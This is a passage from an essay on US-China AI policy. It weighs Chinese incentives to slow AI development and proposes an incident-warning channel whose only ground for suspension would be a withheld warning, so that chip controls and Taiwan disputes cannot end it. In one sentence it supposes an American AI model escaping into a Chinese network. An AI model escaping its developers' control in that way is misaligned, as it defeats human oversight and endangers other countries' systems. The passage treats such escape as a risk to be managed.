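Xiang has a point. Anthropic has separately called for tighter controls on Chinese laboratories' access to advanced computing power, so that democracies have a commanding lead by 2028. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would get for slowing down. Goldstein and Salib at least try to answer that question. Amodei would probably reply that a smaller American lead would leave less time to build AI carefully, but that gives only Americans a reason to support his plan.

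Distrust matters less for narrow duties. China can value a warning that an American model has escaped into one of its networks even if it doesn't believe the United States wants it to prosper.

Disputes over chips or Taiwan could disrupt even a narrow deal. China has suspended military talks because of Taiwan before, and it might suspend incident warnings after new chip controls or an American arms sale to Taiwan. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan before their advantage became permanent.

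That possibility is an argument for having a channel, since accidents are most dangerous when one side already fears that it is running out of time. To protect the channel from other disputes, the drafters could make a withheld warning the only ground for suspension and explicitly exclude chip controls, sanctions and events around Taiwan. China could ignore the clause, but it would then be breaking a specific promise, whereas under the September 2026 text it could stop answering without breaking one. The 1971 agreement had no such protection and still survived the rest of the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.
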